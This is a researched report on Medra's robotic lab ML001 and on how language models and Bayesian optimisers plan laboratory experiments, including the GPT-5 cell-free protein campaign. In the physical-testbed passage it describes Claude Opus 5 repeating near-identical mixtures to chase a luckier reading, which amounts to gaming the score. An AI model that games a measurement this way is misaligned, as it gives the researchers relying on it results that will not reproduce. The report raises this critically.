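Catching such errors matters because a binding test involves so many small actions. Medra hasn't released its success rates, but suppose a run has 60 actions and each succeeds 99% of the time. Only 55% of runs would finish without a mistake. If the system caught and corrected nine out of ten mistakes, 94% of runs would finish without an uncorrected one. A robot that looks impressive in a two-minute video can therefore still fail often on a long protocol.

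As the arm works, sensors record the angle of each pipette tip, how deep it goes into the liquid and the time between additions. People almost never write these details down. Lee gives the example of a sample that only works if someone shakes it for 30 seconds longer, or in a certain way. Medra also keeps images and a record of every motion, which the planning software can use when it revises a protocol. The washes, incubation and plate reading follow, and the measurements go to the AI Experimentalist.

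It isn't clear how often a notification requires a person to step in. Medra's website advertises software that detects errors by camera and resumes the protocol, which would let the arm try another tip. A jammed rack or a spill is harder to recover from. At the A-Lab, these problems stop the work, and a graduate student gets an email and a Slack message, looks through the laboratory's cameras from bed and tries to fix the problem remotely. Medra hasn't said who gets the message at ML001 overnight.

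### How a model moves an arm

Factory robots usually repeat a recorded path. If a tube is a centimetre from where the engineer put it, the gripper misses it. Adding a camera helps because software can find the tube and adjust the path, but an engineer still has to program each new action.

A vision-language-action model is meant to remove most of that programming. It takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the tube in the rotor", and outputs how far to move the gripper in each direction, how to turn it and how far to open its fingers. After a fraction of a second it takes in new images and outputs the next movements, so it can correct itself if the tube slips. Engineers train such a model largely on demonstrations, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and joint positions.

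An ordinary language model can plan the task and may know roughly where to grasp an object, but it can't control the arm's movements. A guest in an interview published by Stanford Engineering explains that an arm needs a new command every ten milliseconds or so, and that a model can learn to give those commands only from data that includes the arm's motion. The internet has plenty of text but very little of this data. A hundred arms working around the clock would produce a lot of it, and Giguère points out that identical grippers make the recordings more consistent. Collecting this data may be one of the better reasons to build such a large laboratory.

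Medra's own use of these models is unclear. Lee said in February that the company puts its own AI on off-the-shelf robots, and TBPN Digest lists vision-language-action models as part of that AI. Giguère writes of a "Vision-Language-Lab-Action model" but doesn't explain what "Lab" adds. In September 2025, though, Medra described "agentic models that have visual and language understanding". That could also mean a language model that chooses from programmed actions, such as "open lid", while ordinary computer vision lines up the gripper. This approach is less flexible but easier to test, and it might well be the sensible choice for a hundred arms repeating binding tests.

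The evidence on laboratory tasks comes mostly from visitors' observations. When Mahajan visited Medra early in 2026, he watched an arm take a sample out of a centrifuge, open a cap and transfer the contents to another vial. In April, Lee was proud that a robot had learned to open and close a glass door easily. Neither account includes the number of failed attempts, and a customer would need to know the success rates.

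Mahajan thinks robots that notice a badly seated tip and correct it are quite close. He thinks robots that can watch a video of a student doing a protocol and then do it themselves are much further off, because most robot models train on household chores, which look very unlike laboratory work, and they often fail even at those. He wrote this in February 2026 and warned that it might be out of date within a year.

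Robots also have trouble seeing glass and clear plastic, and much of the equipment in a wet lab is clear plastic. The University of Toronto Acceleration Consortium's *Lab for AI and automation* lists transparent, bendable and fragile labware among the things that robots perceive badly. It also calls robots' handling of objects "brittle" and says that such failures prevent true round-the-clock autonomy in today's self-driving laboratories.

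### What 5%, 70% and 75% measure

Medra's case for arms rests on a comparison between the few instruments that standard automation can run and the many that its own robots can. The numbers have shifted in the telling:

- In September 2025, Medra said its platform automates "up to 70%" of the instruments scientists already use.
- In April 2026, Giguère wrote that Medra's model can operate more than 75% of existing laboratory instruments, as if it already did.
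- In the same month, Core Memory gave 75% as what Medra could reach "if successful", and as a share of biotechnology tasks, not instruments.

The sources also differ on what the starting figure of 5% means. Giguère says that about 5% of instruments are automated, whereas Core Memory says that about 5% can be automated. Since Core Memory attributes the 75% figure to Lee, and Giguère works for a supplier, it is safer to treat 75% as a goal. The 70% figure is Medra's own claim about a working product, but "up to" means it is a maximum, and the announcement did not list the instruments.

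The 5% figure makes sense for the instruments laboratories already have. Mahajan notes that centrifuges and incubators compatible with automation are already on sale, so a laboratory with enough money could replace its old equipment and automate far more than 5% of it without Medra. Medra's robots would save the customer the cost of replacing the old instruments and the work of checking that the new ones give the same results.

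These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what counts as one instrument. For example, in a laboratory with ten pipettes, a shaker, a plate washer, a plate reader and a centrifuge, robots that could use only the pipettes would operate 10 of the 14 instruments (71%), but only one of the five kinds of instrument (20%). They could not complete a binding test, because that also needs the washer and the reader.

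An experiment can run unattended only if the robots can handle everything in it. If they could use 75% of the kinds of instrument in a laboratory, and an experiment needed six kinds picked at random, they could use all six only 18% of the time. The real figure should be higher, since engineers start with the most common instruments and many experiments use the same ones. Even if the robots could use every instrument, their arms would also have to work reliably and have the right supplies.

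Laboratory work also varies widely. Carroll (2026), in *For automation the wet lab has an incredibly long tail*, expects automation to advance one protocol at a time down a very long list, starting with those where it is worth most. He thinks AI will speed this up by lowering the cost. Medra is betting on the same thing. If its software cuts the $4,000 of preparation in Mahajan's example to $200, the setup cost of a protocol that runs 50 times falls from $80 to $4 a run, and many more protocols become worth automating. The cost of adapting the robots to a new protocol would therefore be more useful to know than the share of instruments they can operate, but Medra hasn't published that cost.

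### What people still do

In December 2025 Medra claimed that its robots could run experiments from start to finish "without any human input", in SiliconANGLE's words. At the opening four months later, people were still unpacking and loading the supplies. A laboratory uses up plates and tips quickly, so someone has to stock the arms before they run overnight. The wheeled robot only moves what people have already put within its reach.

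A more serious limit is that the system can't tell colourless liquids apart, including water, wash buffer and most antibody solutions. People can't do this by eye either, so they rely on labels and remembering what they poured. A robot can read a barcode, but the barcode only identifies what someone meant to put in the bottle. If a technician loads plain buffer where the antibody should be, the arm will pipette it correctly, the log will show the right angles and depths, and every test well will stay dark. A control containing an antibody known to bind would reveal the mistake only if the same mix-up had affected it. If the control came from its own tube, it would glow as usual, and the new antibody would appear not to bind.

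Medra's hiring gives some idea of the remaining work. It advertised for a laboratory manager at ML001, a "hands-on role" covering inventory, safety and keeping the laboratory ready to run. The antibody scientist it wanted to hire would also help with cell culture. Cells need feeding on schedule and can die or become infected, so they tolerate mistakes less well than purified proteins do. An academic wet-lab manager who commented on Mahajan's essay thought work that depends on cell culture was still some way from automation, but expected AI to change laboratories rapidly.

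### Is ML001 the largest in the country?

In February 2026, Medra was still calling the planned laboratory "one of the largest" in the United States. By June, it was calling ML001 the largest. Whether ML001 is the largest depends on which of the obvious measures of size is used.

| Laboratory | Floor area (square feet) | Robots | Published output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML001, San Francisco | 38,000 | about 100 arms | none |
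| Ginkgo's Nebula, Boston | – | 103 to 105 carts planned, each with an arm | more than 100 protocols submitted by May 2026 |
| Recursion, Salt Lake City | – | – | up to 2.2 million experiments a week |
| Lila, new building | 200,000, due in the third quarter of 2026 | – | – |
| M2PC, Washington State | about 31,000, due by 2030 | 97 carts planned, each with an arm | – |

ML001 had a good claim to being the largest laboratory of its kind by floor area when it opened. M2PC, a government laboratory for studying microbes, will be smaller. EMSL, the federal research centre that will house it, gives its area as 30,800 square feet in *Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability*, but has also said 32,000. Lila's building would be five times the size of ML001. Floor area is a weak measure of a laboratory, though, and Medra's figure covers the entire three-storey building, while the hundred arms that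 Core Memory describes were on one floor.

Medra and Ginkgo have about the same number of robot arms. Index.vn's *Ginkgo Bioworks Q1 2026 earnings call highlights* reports that in May Ginkgo had connected more than 50 devices at Nebula and expected to link 103 to 105 carts. If it has linked them all, it has as many arms as ML001 had at its opening, or slightly more. Medra's arms use pipettes and centrifuges as well as moving plates, so the number of arms alone isn't enough to compare what the two labs can do.

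Recursion's throughput is far higher than any figure Medra has released. Recursion, a drug company, treats cells in plates with 1,536 wells and photographs them under microscopes. If it counts each well as one experiment, its 2.2 million experiments a week would fill about 1,430 plates, or some 200 a day. Riddle reports that GPT-5's project at Ginkgo ran more than 30,000 experiments in six months. At its top speed, Recursion could pass that total in under three hours. The comparison favors Recursion because it does much the same thing to every plate. Different people might also count a single antibody test at ML001 as one experiment or as 96.

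Recursion may not belong on the list, because Scientific American describes an AI system that analyses the company's images, not one that chooses its experiments. A narrow definition can also leave a laboratory with far fewer competitors. PNNL's scientists believe that their AMP2, which occupies a 1,800-square-foot room, is the world's largest autonomous-capable system for experiments on microbes that live without oxygen. Medra's claim is broader and could have been true on opening day if "largest" means floor area and "autonomous" excludes Recursion.

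## How does the system work out why an experiment failed?

A laboratory with a hundred robot arms can produce failed experiments quickly, so it is important to find out why they failed. New assays usually fail at first because scientists adapt the protocol from one that worked on a different protein, in a different laboratory or on different machines. Even a test that works well by hand can fail when robots run it. Rockefeller University's *Developing a Robust Assay* explains that shrinking a test to fit small wells changes how liquids mix and evaporate, how accurately a machine dispenses them and sometimes how fast the reaction goes. The university recommends a pilot study that uses the same plates, machines, controls and waiting times as the final screen.

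In an antibody binding test, the settings that scientists most often tune are:

- how much target protein they put on the plastic
- how they block the plate, which means covering the bare plastic with a harmless protein so that antibodies don't stick to it
- the concentration of the antibody, and how long and how warm they keep it in the well
- the number of washes and how hard they are
- the amount of the second molecule, which attaches to the antibody and gives off light

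These settings affect one another. A weak antibody solution may need a longer wait, and a strong one may need more washing. A scientist who tunes one setting at a time can therefore miss the best combination.

Rockefeller University's *From Research Assay to Screening and Structure-Activity Relationships* divides a binding assay into three largely independent parts: the interaction, the means of capturing it on the plate, and the detection. When a test fails, a scientist can check each part separately. For example, if antibody stuck directly to bare plastic doesn't light up, the fault is in the detection, so there is no point in changing the target protein.

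### How good is the test?

Before trusting an assay, scientists compare two sets of control wells. In a binding test, the positive controls contain an antibody known to bind the target and the negative controls contain none. The Z′-factor measures how clearly the two sets differ:

Z′ = 1 − 3(σp + σn) / |μp − μn|

Here μp and μn are the average readings of the positive and negative controls, and σp and σn are their standard deviations, which measure how much the readings vary from well to well.

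Suppose the positive wells average 100 units of light and the negative wells 20, with standard deviations of 5 and 4. Then Z′ is 1 − 27/80, or 0.66. If the standard deviations were 15 and 10, Z′ would be 1 − 75/80, or 0.06.

The formula measures the gap between two limits, three standard deviations below the positive average and three above the negative average, as a share of the distance between the averages. In the first test, the limits are 85 and 32, so the gap is 53 units, or 66% of that distance. In the second test, the limits are 55 and 50, so the gap is only 5 units.

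*Facile high-throughput forward chemical genetic screening by in situ monitoring* classes a Z′ above 0.5 as excellent, anything above 0 as acceptable, and a negative value as unacceptable. The second test is just acceptable, but it would make weakly binding antibodies hard to tell from those that don't bind. Suppose a weakly binding antibody reads 40. In the first test, that is five standard deviations above the negative controls, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. In the second, it is only two, and if the readings follow a bell curve, about 23 of every 1,000 antibodies that don't bind would read at least as high.

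Estimating a standard deviation accurately takes many wells. *High-throughput bactericidal assays for monoclonal antibody screening against antimicrobial resistant Neisseria gonorrhoeae* describes checking an antibody screen with 48 positive and 48 negative controls, enough to fill a plate. A high Z′ can also mislead if the positive control binds much more strongly than the antibodies the laboratory hopes to find.

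The controls also help locate a fault. If the positive control is dim, something is probably wrong with the plate, the washing or the detection. If it is bright and only the new antibodies are dark, either they don't bind or something went wrong with them before they reached the well.

### The antibodies that read zero

Lee told Core Memory how Medra's software came up with the extra mixing step for one customer's antibodies. When the first test read zero, the agent narrowed the cause to two hypotheses and designed a test to distinguish them. It then proposed adding a vortexing step partway through the protocol, in which a machine shakes the tube in fast, tiny circles to mix the liquid. Binding rose to more than 70%, and no automation engineer took part.

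The account leaves out what the two hypotheses were and what the 70% is a percentage of. It could be the share of the customer's antibodies that bound, or the brightness of the wells compared with a positive control. The remedy suggests that one hypothesis was about mixing. Perhaps the antibodies had clumped or settled in their tube, so too few reached the target. The other could plausibly have been that the target protein lost its shape when it stuck to the plastic, so the antibodies could no longer bind to it.

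To decide between these two, a laboratory could split one tube of antibody, vortex half of it and run both halves on the same plate. Suppose each hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.5. If poor mixing was the problem, the vortexed half should glow with a probability of, say, 0.9. If the target was damaged, the probability might be 0.2. It isn't zero because hard mixing can make antibodies stick to things other than their target. If the vortexed wells then glow, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of poor mixing:

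(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82

If the wells stayed dark, the probability would drop to 0.11. Either result would be informative because the two hypotheses predict different outcomes. Repeating the original test would probably give zero again under both hypotheses and leave the probabilities nearly unchanged.

The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If poor mixing had seemed only 20% likely, the same glow would have raised it to 53%. The rule also divides probability only among the listed hypotheses, so the 0.82 means very little if the real cause was something else, such as a bad batch of wash buffer that someone replaced between the two runs. Medra hasn't said whether its agent calculates probabilities or reasons about the alternatives in words.

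The 0.2 is the weakest number in the calculation. Laboratories usually mix antibodies gently because hard shaking can unfold proteins and make them clump. Clumped antibodies may stick to almost anything, which would make the wells glow even if the antibodies recognised the target no better than before. A few extra sets of wells on the same plate would test this explanation and some others.

| Extra wells | Expected if vortexing fixed poor mixing | Alternative explanation they test |
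|---|---|---|
| Vortexed antibody, no target on the plate | Dark | Vortexing makes the antibody stick to the plate |
| Vortexed antibody, unrelated protein on the plate | Dark | Vortexing makes the antibody stick to any protein |
| A different antibody, known not to bind the target, also vortexed | Dark | Vortexing makes every antibody sticky |
| Unvortexed antibody that waited just as long | Dark | The extra time made the difference |
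| An antibody known to bind the target | Bright | The target is damaged or the detection has failed |

With these controls, a damaged target would be much less likely to produce the whole expected pattern. If it had a 0.02 chance of producing that pattern instead of 0.2, and poor mixing still had a 0.9 chance, the probability that poor mixing was the cause would rise to 0.98. The laboratory could also mix free target protein into the antibody beforehand. If the binding is genuine, the free protein should occupy the antibodies and dim the wells.

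Core Memory doesn't mention any controls, so the customer's antibodies may have bound properly or just become sticky. Zitnik describes the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal" in biomedicine, which fits this case. *Closed-Loop Molecular Design with Calibrated Deference* (2026) reports similar reasoning by an agent designing molecules for batteries. The agent ranked the possible mechanisms behind a failure and identified experiments to tell them apart. It then derived a new design from the most likely mechanism, as a prediction the laboratory could test.

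### Bad results and missing results

A reading of zero can also mean that the instrument failed to measure something that was there. *La Agente Óptima* (Müller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes how ÓPTIMA, an agent that sets up and supervises chemistry experiments, investigated a reported yield of exactly zero at the operator's request. The laboratory's software had marked the analysis as successful. The agent retrieved the raw spectrum, estimated the background noise and confirmed that the instrument had made all 32 scans. The spectrum had a strong signal elsewhere but no peak where the product should have been, so the zero was real. The agent's supervising program would also have stopped the work after five such results in a row, because that would suggest a broken instrument.

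ÓPTIMA did less well on another task, mixing ethanol and a detergent so that droplets would meet a surface at an angle of 65°. Its program recorded every failed experiment as 180°, an extremely bad score. One experiment failed because the equipment couldn't make a mixture with 60% ethanol. The next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. Two later experiments at 30–36%, close to the best results so far, failed because a light behind the droplet had shifted slightly and the software could no longer trace the droplet's outline.

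A human researcher found the shifted light, but the agent worked out that its program was scoring missing measurements as bad ones and proposed leaving them out. Those false scores had directed the search toward lower ethanol concentrations. The best result, 67.8°, came from the highest concentration the equipment could make.

The equivalent mistake in a binding test would be to record zero binding for a well that never received its antibody. ML001's arms can detect a missing pipette tip, but this helps only if the planning software treats the well as unmeasured.

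### Choosing the next conditions

Once the antibody binds, the laboratory still has to tune the test. For example, trying three levels each of antibody concentration, waiting time, temperature and number of washes would take 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 conditions, or 243 wells if the laboratory tests each condition three times.

A full grid tests every combination of settings. A fractional design tests a part of the grid chosen so that each level of each setting appears equally often. Nine conditions are enough to estimate the effect of each setting, but only if the settings don't influence one another. If a warm plate helps during a short wait and harms during a long one, nine conditions can't separate that interaction from the effects of the other settings. A 27-condition design works better, although it still can't separate the combined effects of some pairs of settings from those of other pairs.

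Bayesian optimisation chooses conditions as results arrive. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the conditions tested so far. The model predicts the result for every untested condition and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A rule then picks the next condition or batch, and the model updates with the new results. The last row below shows one possible schedule, with nine conditions to start and four further rounds of three.

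| Plan | Conditions | Wells, in triplicate | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 81 | 243 | 1 |
| Larger fractional design | 27 | 81 | 1 |
| Smaller fractional design | 9 | 27 | 1 |
| Bayesian optimisation (example) | 21 | 63 | 5 |

A common rule for picking the next condition is expected improvement, the average amount by which a condition would beat the best result so far, with any worse result counting as zero:

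EI = (μ − f\*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − f\*) / σ

In the formula, μ is the predicted result, σ is its uncertainty and f\* is the best result so far. Φ(z) is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z.

Suppose the best condition so far gives 60% of the positive control's signal, and the model makes these predictions for three untested conditions:

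| Condition | Predicted signal | Uncertainty | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, close to the current best | 62% | 2 | 2.2 |
| B, with a much longer wait | 55% | 15 | 3.8 |
| C, with a much lower concentration | 40% | 10 | 0.1 |

For B, z is −5/15, or −0.33, and the formula gives −5 × 0.37 + 15 × 0.38, or about 3.8. The rule picks B even though its predicted signal is lower than the current best, because its actual signal might be far higher. If B then gives 71%, A is no longer worth testing, but if B gives 50% and the prediction for A hasn't changed, A is the next to be tested.

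If the laboratory's software maximises brightness alone, it may settle on conditions in which every well glows, including the negative controls. The difference between the test wells and the negative controls is a safer goal, and so is Z′.

Parsaee, Stahn and colleagues (2026), in *A data-driven evaluation of optimization techniques in cell culture media*, compared Bayesian optimisation with fixed designs using simulations based on six published datasets. The datasets recorded how well cells grew in different nutrient mixtures, and two involved 29 ingredients. Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process found the best mixture in substantially fewer tests than fixed designs or random search. One of the two comparisons put fixed designs at a disadvantage because any mixture in a design that wasn't in the data was replaced with the nearest one available. The other comparison didn't have this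 restriction. *Optimized Machine Learning for Autonomous Enzymatic Reaction Intensification in a Self‐Driving Lab* also found Bayesian optimisation with expected improvement to be the most efficient method, in its case for tuning five settings of an enzyme reaction.

Running fewer tests can take longer. If a binding test takes a day, the full grid takes one day on three plates, while the five-round schedule takes five days. For four settings, a laboratory with plenty of antibody may as well run the grid. Bayesian optimisation is the better choice for seven settings, where a grid would need 2,187 conditions and 6,561 wells, or about 69 plates. It is also better when the antibody is scarce, as is often the case early in drug discovery.

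### What a language model adds

None of the 81 conditions includes vortexing. If the antibodies had clumped in their tube, every condition might have read close to zero, and an optimiser would have had almost nothing to learn from. The optimiser can adjust the temperature but can't add a step that nobody put on its list. A language model can propose new steps because it was trained on many papers and protocols that describe how people fixed similar problems. It can also choose sensible ranges before the first experiment, which matters because a grid with all its concentrations too low will fail however well the software searches it.

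Medra may be able to add knowledge that isn't in the papers. Its customers own the data about their molecules, but Medra keeps what it learns about the process, such as how long to vortex a sample and how to angle the pipette. If the same kind of failure recurs across many customers' tests, the agent could use those records to set better starting probabilities for the possible causes than it could from the published literature.

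Prior knowledge can also mislead a model. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to improve the protein TrpB by changing its amino acids. When given the protein's name, GPT-5.4 chose too many aromatic amino acids, which contain a ring of atoms, although these did worse on average. TrpB helps to make tryptophan, which is aromatic, so the name may have prompted this choice. In a chemistry task, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best of the available ligands, molecules that attach to the catalyst and change how it works.

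Interpreting antibody experiments seems to be difficult for models as well. *TxBench* (Ramasamy, Le and colleagues) tests AI agents on 100 problems based on real antibody discovery experiments. LatchBio, the company behind the benchmark, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 70.5% on judging which targets were worth pursuing, but that all three leading models had difficulty with decisions about assays and screening.

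### Language models against standard optimisers

Akke and colleagues compared five language models with statistical optimisers on seven datasets covering proteins, chemical reactions and materials. The experiments had already been done, so the researchers could look up the result of each choice. Each method chose 30 to 100 experiments, in batches of 3 to 10. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and the best statistical method scores 1, no way of using the language models reached 1 on average, though they beat the best statistical method on two datasets. Describing the real task to the models instead of disguising it helped about as much as one extra batch of experiments, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true benefit could be zero.

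The models' main weakness was staying too close to what they had already tried. They mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning, but then picked candidates similar to the past results they were shown. They also changed their estimates too much after each new batch. Telling them to explore more made no difference. Giving them a statistical tool helped somewhat, and they explored even more when the researchers hid the past results and let the models learn from them only through the tool. For a binding test, this suggests letting the language model propose the steps and ranges while a statistical program picks the concentrations and times.

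MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Leading language models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on five sets of chemical reactions. However, two of the five involved Suzuki coupling, a widely studied reaction that Akke and colleagues avoided partly because the models seemed to know it well, so some of the advantage may have come from memory. MacKnight and colleagues recommend language models for choosing among many distinct options, such as catalysts and solvents, on a tight budget, and Bayesian optimisation for continuous settings and unfamiliar chemistry. Both of the latter conditions apply to a binding test on a customer's new antibody, because most of the test's settings are continuous and the antibody is unfamiliar.

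There is also some doubt about whether the models learn from results at all. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) replaced the true results with shuffled ones, and the language models did no worse. Akke and colleagues suggest another reason for this, which is that shuffling leaves the same candidates in the list, so a model that stays close to the list will search in the same places.

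All these comparisons used recorded data. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a small comparison on a real robot. The robot mixed red, yellow and blue food colouring with water to match the light absorption of a target mixture. They compared Claude Opus 5, which wasn't told that the task involved colour, with Bayesian optimisation on three targets. The table gives the number of mixtures each method needed, out of a maximum of 48.

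| Target | Bayesian optimisation | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | no match | 11 |

The language model won every time, but each method had only one attempt per target. The Bayesian program also had to start with 12 random mixtures, and on two of the targets Opus 5 finished before the program would have made its first non-random choice. Opus 5 started with an equal mixture of all four liquids, then tried each liquid alone. Better starting mixtures could have helped the program narrow the gap considerably, though they might not have changed the result on the third target.

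Opus 5 also kept repeating nearly the same mixture to get a luckier reading once it had concluded that the remaining error was measurement noise. On the third target, it even ran simulations to work out how best to do this. This would be harmful in assay development because a binding test would produce one impressive well that the next run couldn't reproduce. A simple safeguard is to judge each condition by the average of its repeats, never by its best well.

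In a harder physical test, however, a team of chemists outperformed a language model. Müller and colleagues summarise this experiment by Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*. The chemists and the model each had 160 experiments to find a good catalyst. The chemists tried more varied recipes and found a better one than the model did in either of its two runs. The model also made reasoning errors that became apparent only when people inspected its work.

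Several groups now combine the two approaches. In *Large language models as uncertainty-calibrated optimizers for experimental discovery* (2026), Ranković, Griffiths and Schwaller train a language model together with a Gaussian process, because language models contain a lot of scientific knowledge but estimate their own uncertainty poorly. In *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* (2026), Cissé, Cooper and colleagues found that combinations beat Bayesian optimisation alone. They also found that language models without an optimiser did best when they chose one experiment at a time. That would suit a slow chemical reaction, but a binding test on a 96-well plate needs dozens of choices at once.

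## How well do AI systems that run their own experiments perform?

Medra has published very little that measures how well its system works. Its launch release gives no success rate, running time, or comparison with another way of doing the same work. Lee's story of the antibodies that bound after extra mixing includes a number but no baseline. Core Memory reported in April that five customers had experiments scheduled at ML001, so customers may have unpublished results. The same reporter warned that people have been overpromising on laboratory automation and "AI scientists" for two decades.

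If Medra publishes a figure, it may well be about speed, which is easy to quote misleadingly. Suppose robots screen 1,000 antibodies in eight hours and a technician takes two weeks. The comparison is fair if both start with finished antibodies and a working assay. But if the robots first needed three months of setup, the technician would have finished long before they did. Errors matter too, because a fast screen that misses a third of the good antibodies may cost a drug company more than a slow one that finds them.

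Other groups have published much more about their systems. Separating reliability, optimisation and discovery makes their results easier to judge. Reliability means that the machines carry out the plan correctly, run after run. Optimisation means improving a number by searching among options that people set out beforehand. Discovery means finding something that the people who set up the search did not expect. A laboratory can be very reliable without discovering anything, and a campaign designed for optimisation usually provides little evidence about discovery.

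### GPT-5 and the price of a protein

Biologists usually make a protein by putting its gene into living cells. In cell-free protein synthesis, they break cells open and use the contents, called the lysate. They add DNA that encodes the protein to the lysate, along with building blocks, salts and a source of energy. The method is useful for testing new protein designs, but the ingredients are expensive. They also interact, so it often isn't obvious whether more of one will help or hurt, according to OpenAI.

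OpenAI and Ginkgo asked GPT-5 to lower the cost per gram of one protein. They chose a version of green fluorescent protein, whose glow lets a plate reader measure how much protein each well has made. GPT-5 designed 384-well plates. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 recipes, plus controls. Ginkgo's robots mixed the recipes, left them for about 20 hours and measured the glow. Software sent the results back to GPT-5, which designed the next round. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes six rounds over six months.

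| Round | Plates | Recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 worked from its training alone |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Some of the extra ingredients GPT-5 had asked for |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, a computer, fuller measurements, a competing group's paper, better DNA and lysate |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same setup as round 4 |
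| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Selection of designs by a scoring guide that experts had written |

The often-quoted total of 36,000 recipes covers about 100 more plates than these six rounds used. The last three rounds took two months, or about four plates a day.

The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the lowest published cost, $698, from Olsen and colleagues in 2025. It also made 27% more protein per litre. Five other recipes cost between $425 and $470 a gram, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to one lucky measurement.

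The campaign is good but narrow evidence of reliability. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. In one, GPT-5 changed a fixed volume to make room for other ingredients, so the wells held too much liquid. In the other, it made a mistake converting nanolitres to microlitres, and every well contained only two sugars, glucose and ribose. But this count includes only errors that got past an automatic check, and GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the team needed because some would fail that check. Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the instructions for the robots, and GPT-5 only filled in recipes.

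People also had to fix the chemistry. In the first round, copies of the same recipe often gave very different results, with a typical spread of more than 40% of the average. GPT-5 usefully flagged this in its notebook entries, but people had to find the cause and test the remedy by hand. Ginkgo's staff diluted some ingredients so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and replaced one that kept coming out of solution. The typical spread then fell to 17%.

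### Where the 40% came from

The campaign is strongest as evidence of optimisation, though it is hard to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5. A litre of Olsen's mixture cost $1,676 and made 2.39 grams of protein, while a litre of the best new mixture cost about $1,283 and made 3.04 grams. The cheaper mixture alone would have cut the cost of protein to about $537 a gram, and the higher output alone would have cut it to about $551, so the two contributed about equally.

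Lysate and DNA make up more than 90% of the cost of Olsen's mixture. The new recipe uses less of both, which accounts for roughly five sixths of the saving per litre. All six of the best recipes contain identical amounts of lysate and DNA, so these amounts may have been a fixed part of the workflow rather than something GPT-5 chose. The rest of the saving came from the other ingredients, which GPT-5 did choose.

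The higher output also has several possible causes. The biggest jump came in round 4, when GPT-5 gained access to the internet, a computer and Olsen's paper. But Ginkgo's scientists had just improved the lysate and the DNA, so the design can't separate the model's contribution from theirs. Testing round 3's best recipes with the new lysate on a few plates would have mostly resolved this.

The $698 baseline is also weaker than it looks, because it comes from Olsen's published numbers rather than from a test of Olsen's recipe alongside the new ones with the same lysate. The headline result comes from small tubes that people filled by hand. In the robots' 384-well plates, the $422 recipe made only 0.29 grams per litre, compared with roughly 0.25 for Olsen's. The reaction needs oxygen and probably gets more in a tube. Another of GPT-5's recipes made 0.72 grams per litre in plates, but its yield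 varied widely between replicates.

There is less evidence that these systems make discoveries. After the first rounds, GPT-5 suggested adding more than 20 ingredients, including ribose and cheaper forms of the building blocks for RNA. It proposed these before it had seen Olsen's paper, which is impressive, but the ideas weren't new, because Olsen's group had also found these ingredients to be important.

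GPT-5 also looked for patterns in the results. For example, recipes with spermidine, a cheap molecule that may stabilise RNA, had a median output of 0.253 grams per litre in the last round, against 0.131 for those without. Spermidine may not have caused the difference, because GPT-5 chose which recipes got it and may have added it mostly to recipes that were already good. OpenAI and Ginkgo call the explanations for these patterns plausible but say they need to be tested in further experiments.

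The recipe may not work for other proteins, either. The team tried one of its best recipes on 12 more. A standard method detected six of them and a more sensitive one detected nine, so the recipe barely worked or failed for at least three. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* called the results measurable but the limitations significant, which seems fair.

The campaign's most important limitation is that nobody gave the same robots and 480 plates to a Bayesian optimisation program or a team of biochemists for comparison. Statistical programs often match or beat language models on recorded data, so one of them might also have reached $422. The campaign shows that GPT-5 with a large robotic laboratory can improve a difficult mixture, but not that GPT-5 was necessary to do so.

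### GPT-5.4 and an additive it doubted

A later project gave the AI system more freedom. An agent called Maria runs Molecule.one's robotic chemistry laboratory. In March 2026, Molecule.one and OpenAI asked GPT-5.4 for ways to improve one of several important types of reaction. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes the results.

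The reaction was Chan–Lam coupling, which joins a nitrogen atom in one molecule to a carbon atom in another. Many medicines contain such bonds. The reaction usually has a low yield when the nitrogen belongs to a primary sulfonamide, a group of atoms related to those in some cancer drugs and antibiotics. Yield is the share of the possible product that a chemist gets. When it is low, chemists may have to give up on a promising drug because they can't make enough of it.

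The work went through these stages:

1. Chemists wrote prompts suggesting broad strategies, and GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of research proposals.
2. Chemists reviewed the top proposals after each of three phases and steered the model. After one phase, for example, they told it to keep the same starting materials and vary the reaction conditions.
3. Chemists picked four proposals for testing. One was to add mild oxidants such as TEMPO, a stable compound that reacts readily with molecules that have an unpaired electron.
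4. Maria turned the proposal into detailed laboratory plans, with small corrections from people. The largest was to avoid one solvent, DMSO, which might have reacted with some of the stronger oxidants.
5. Maria's laboratory ran about 5,000 reactions and the system analysed them. It then planned a second, more focused round of about the same size.

Across 10,080 reactions, TEMPO stood out among the ten oxidants tested. Under the best conditions, it raised the average yield from 16.6% to 25.2% and the share of reactions with a yield above 30% from 15.6% to 37.5%. Yields improved with 88% of the boronic acids (the partners that supply the carbon) and 83% of the sulfonamides. In the second round, a much cheaper relative of TEMPO worked nearly as well.

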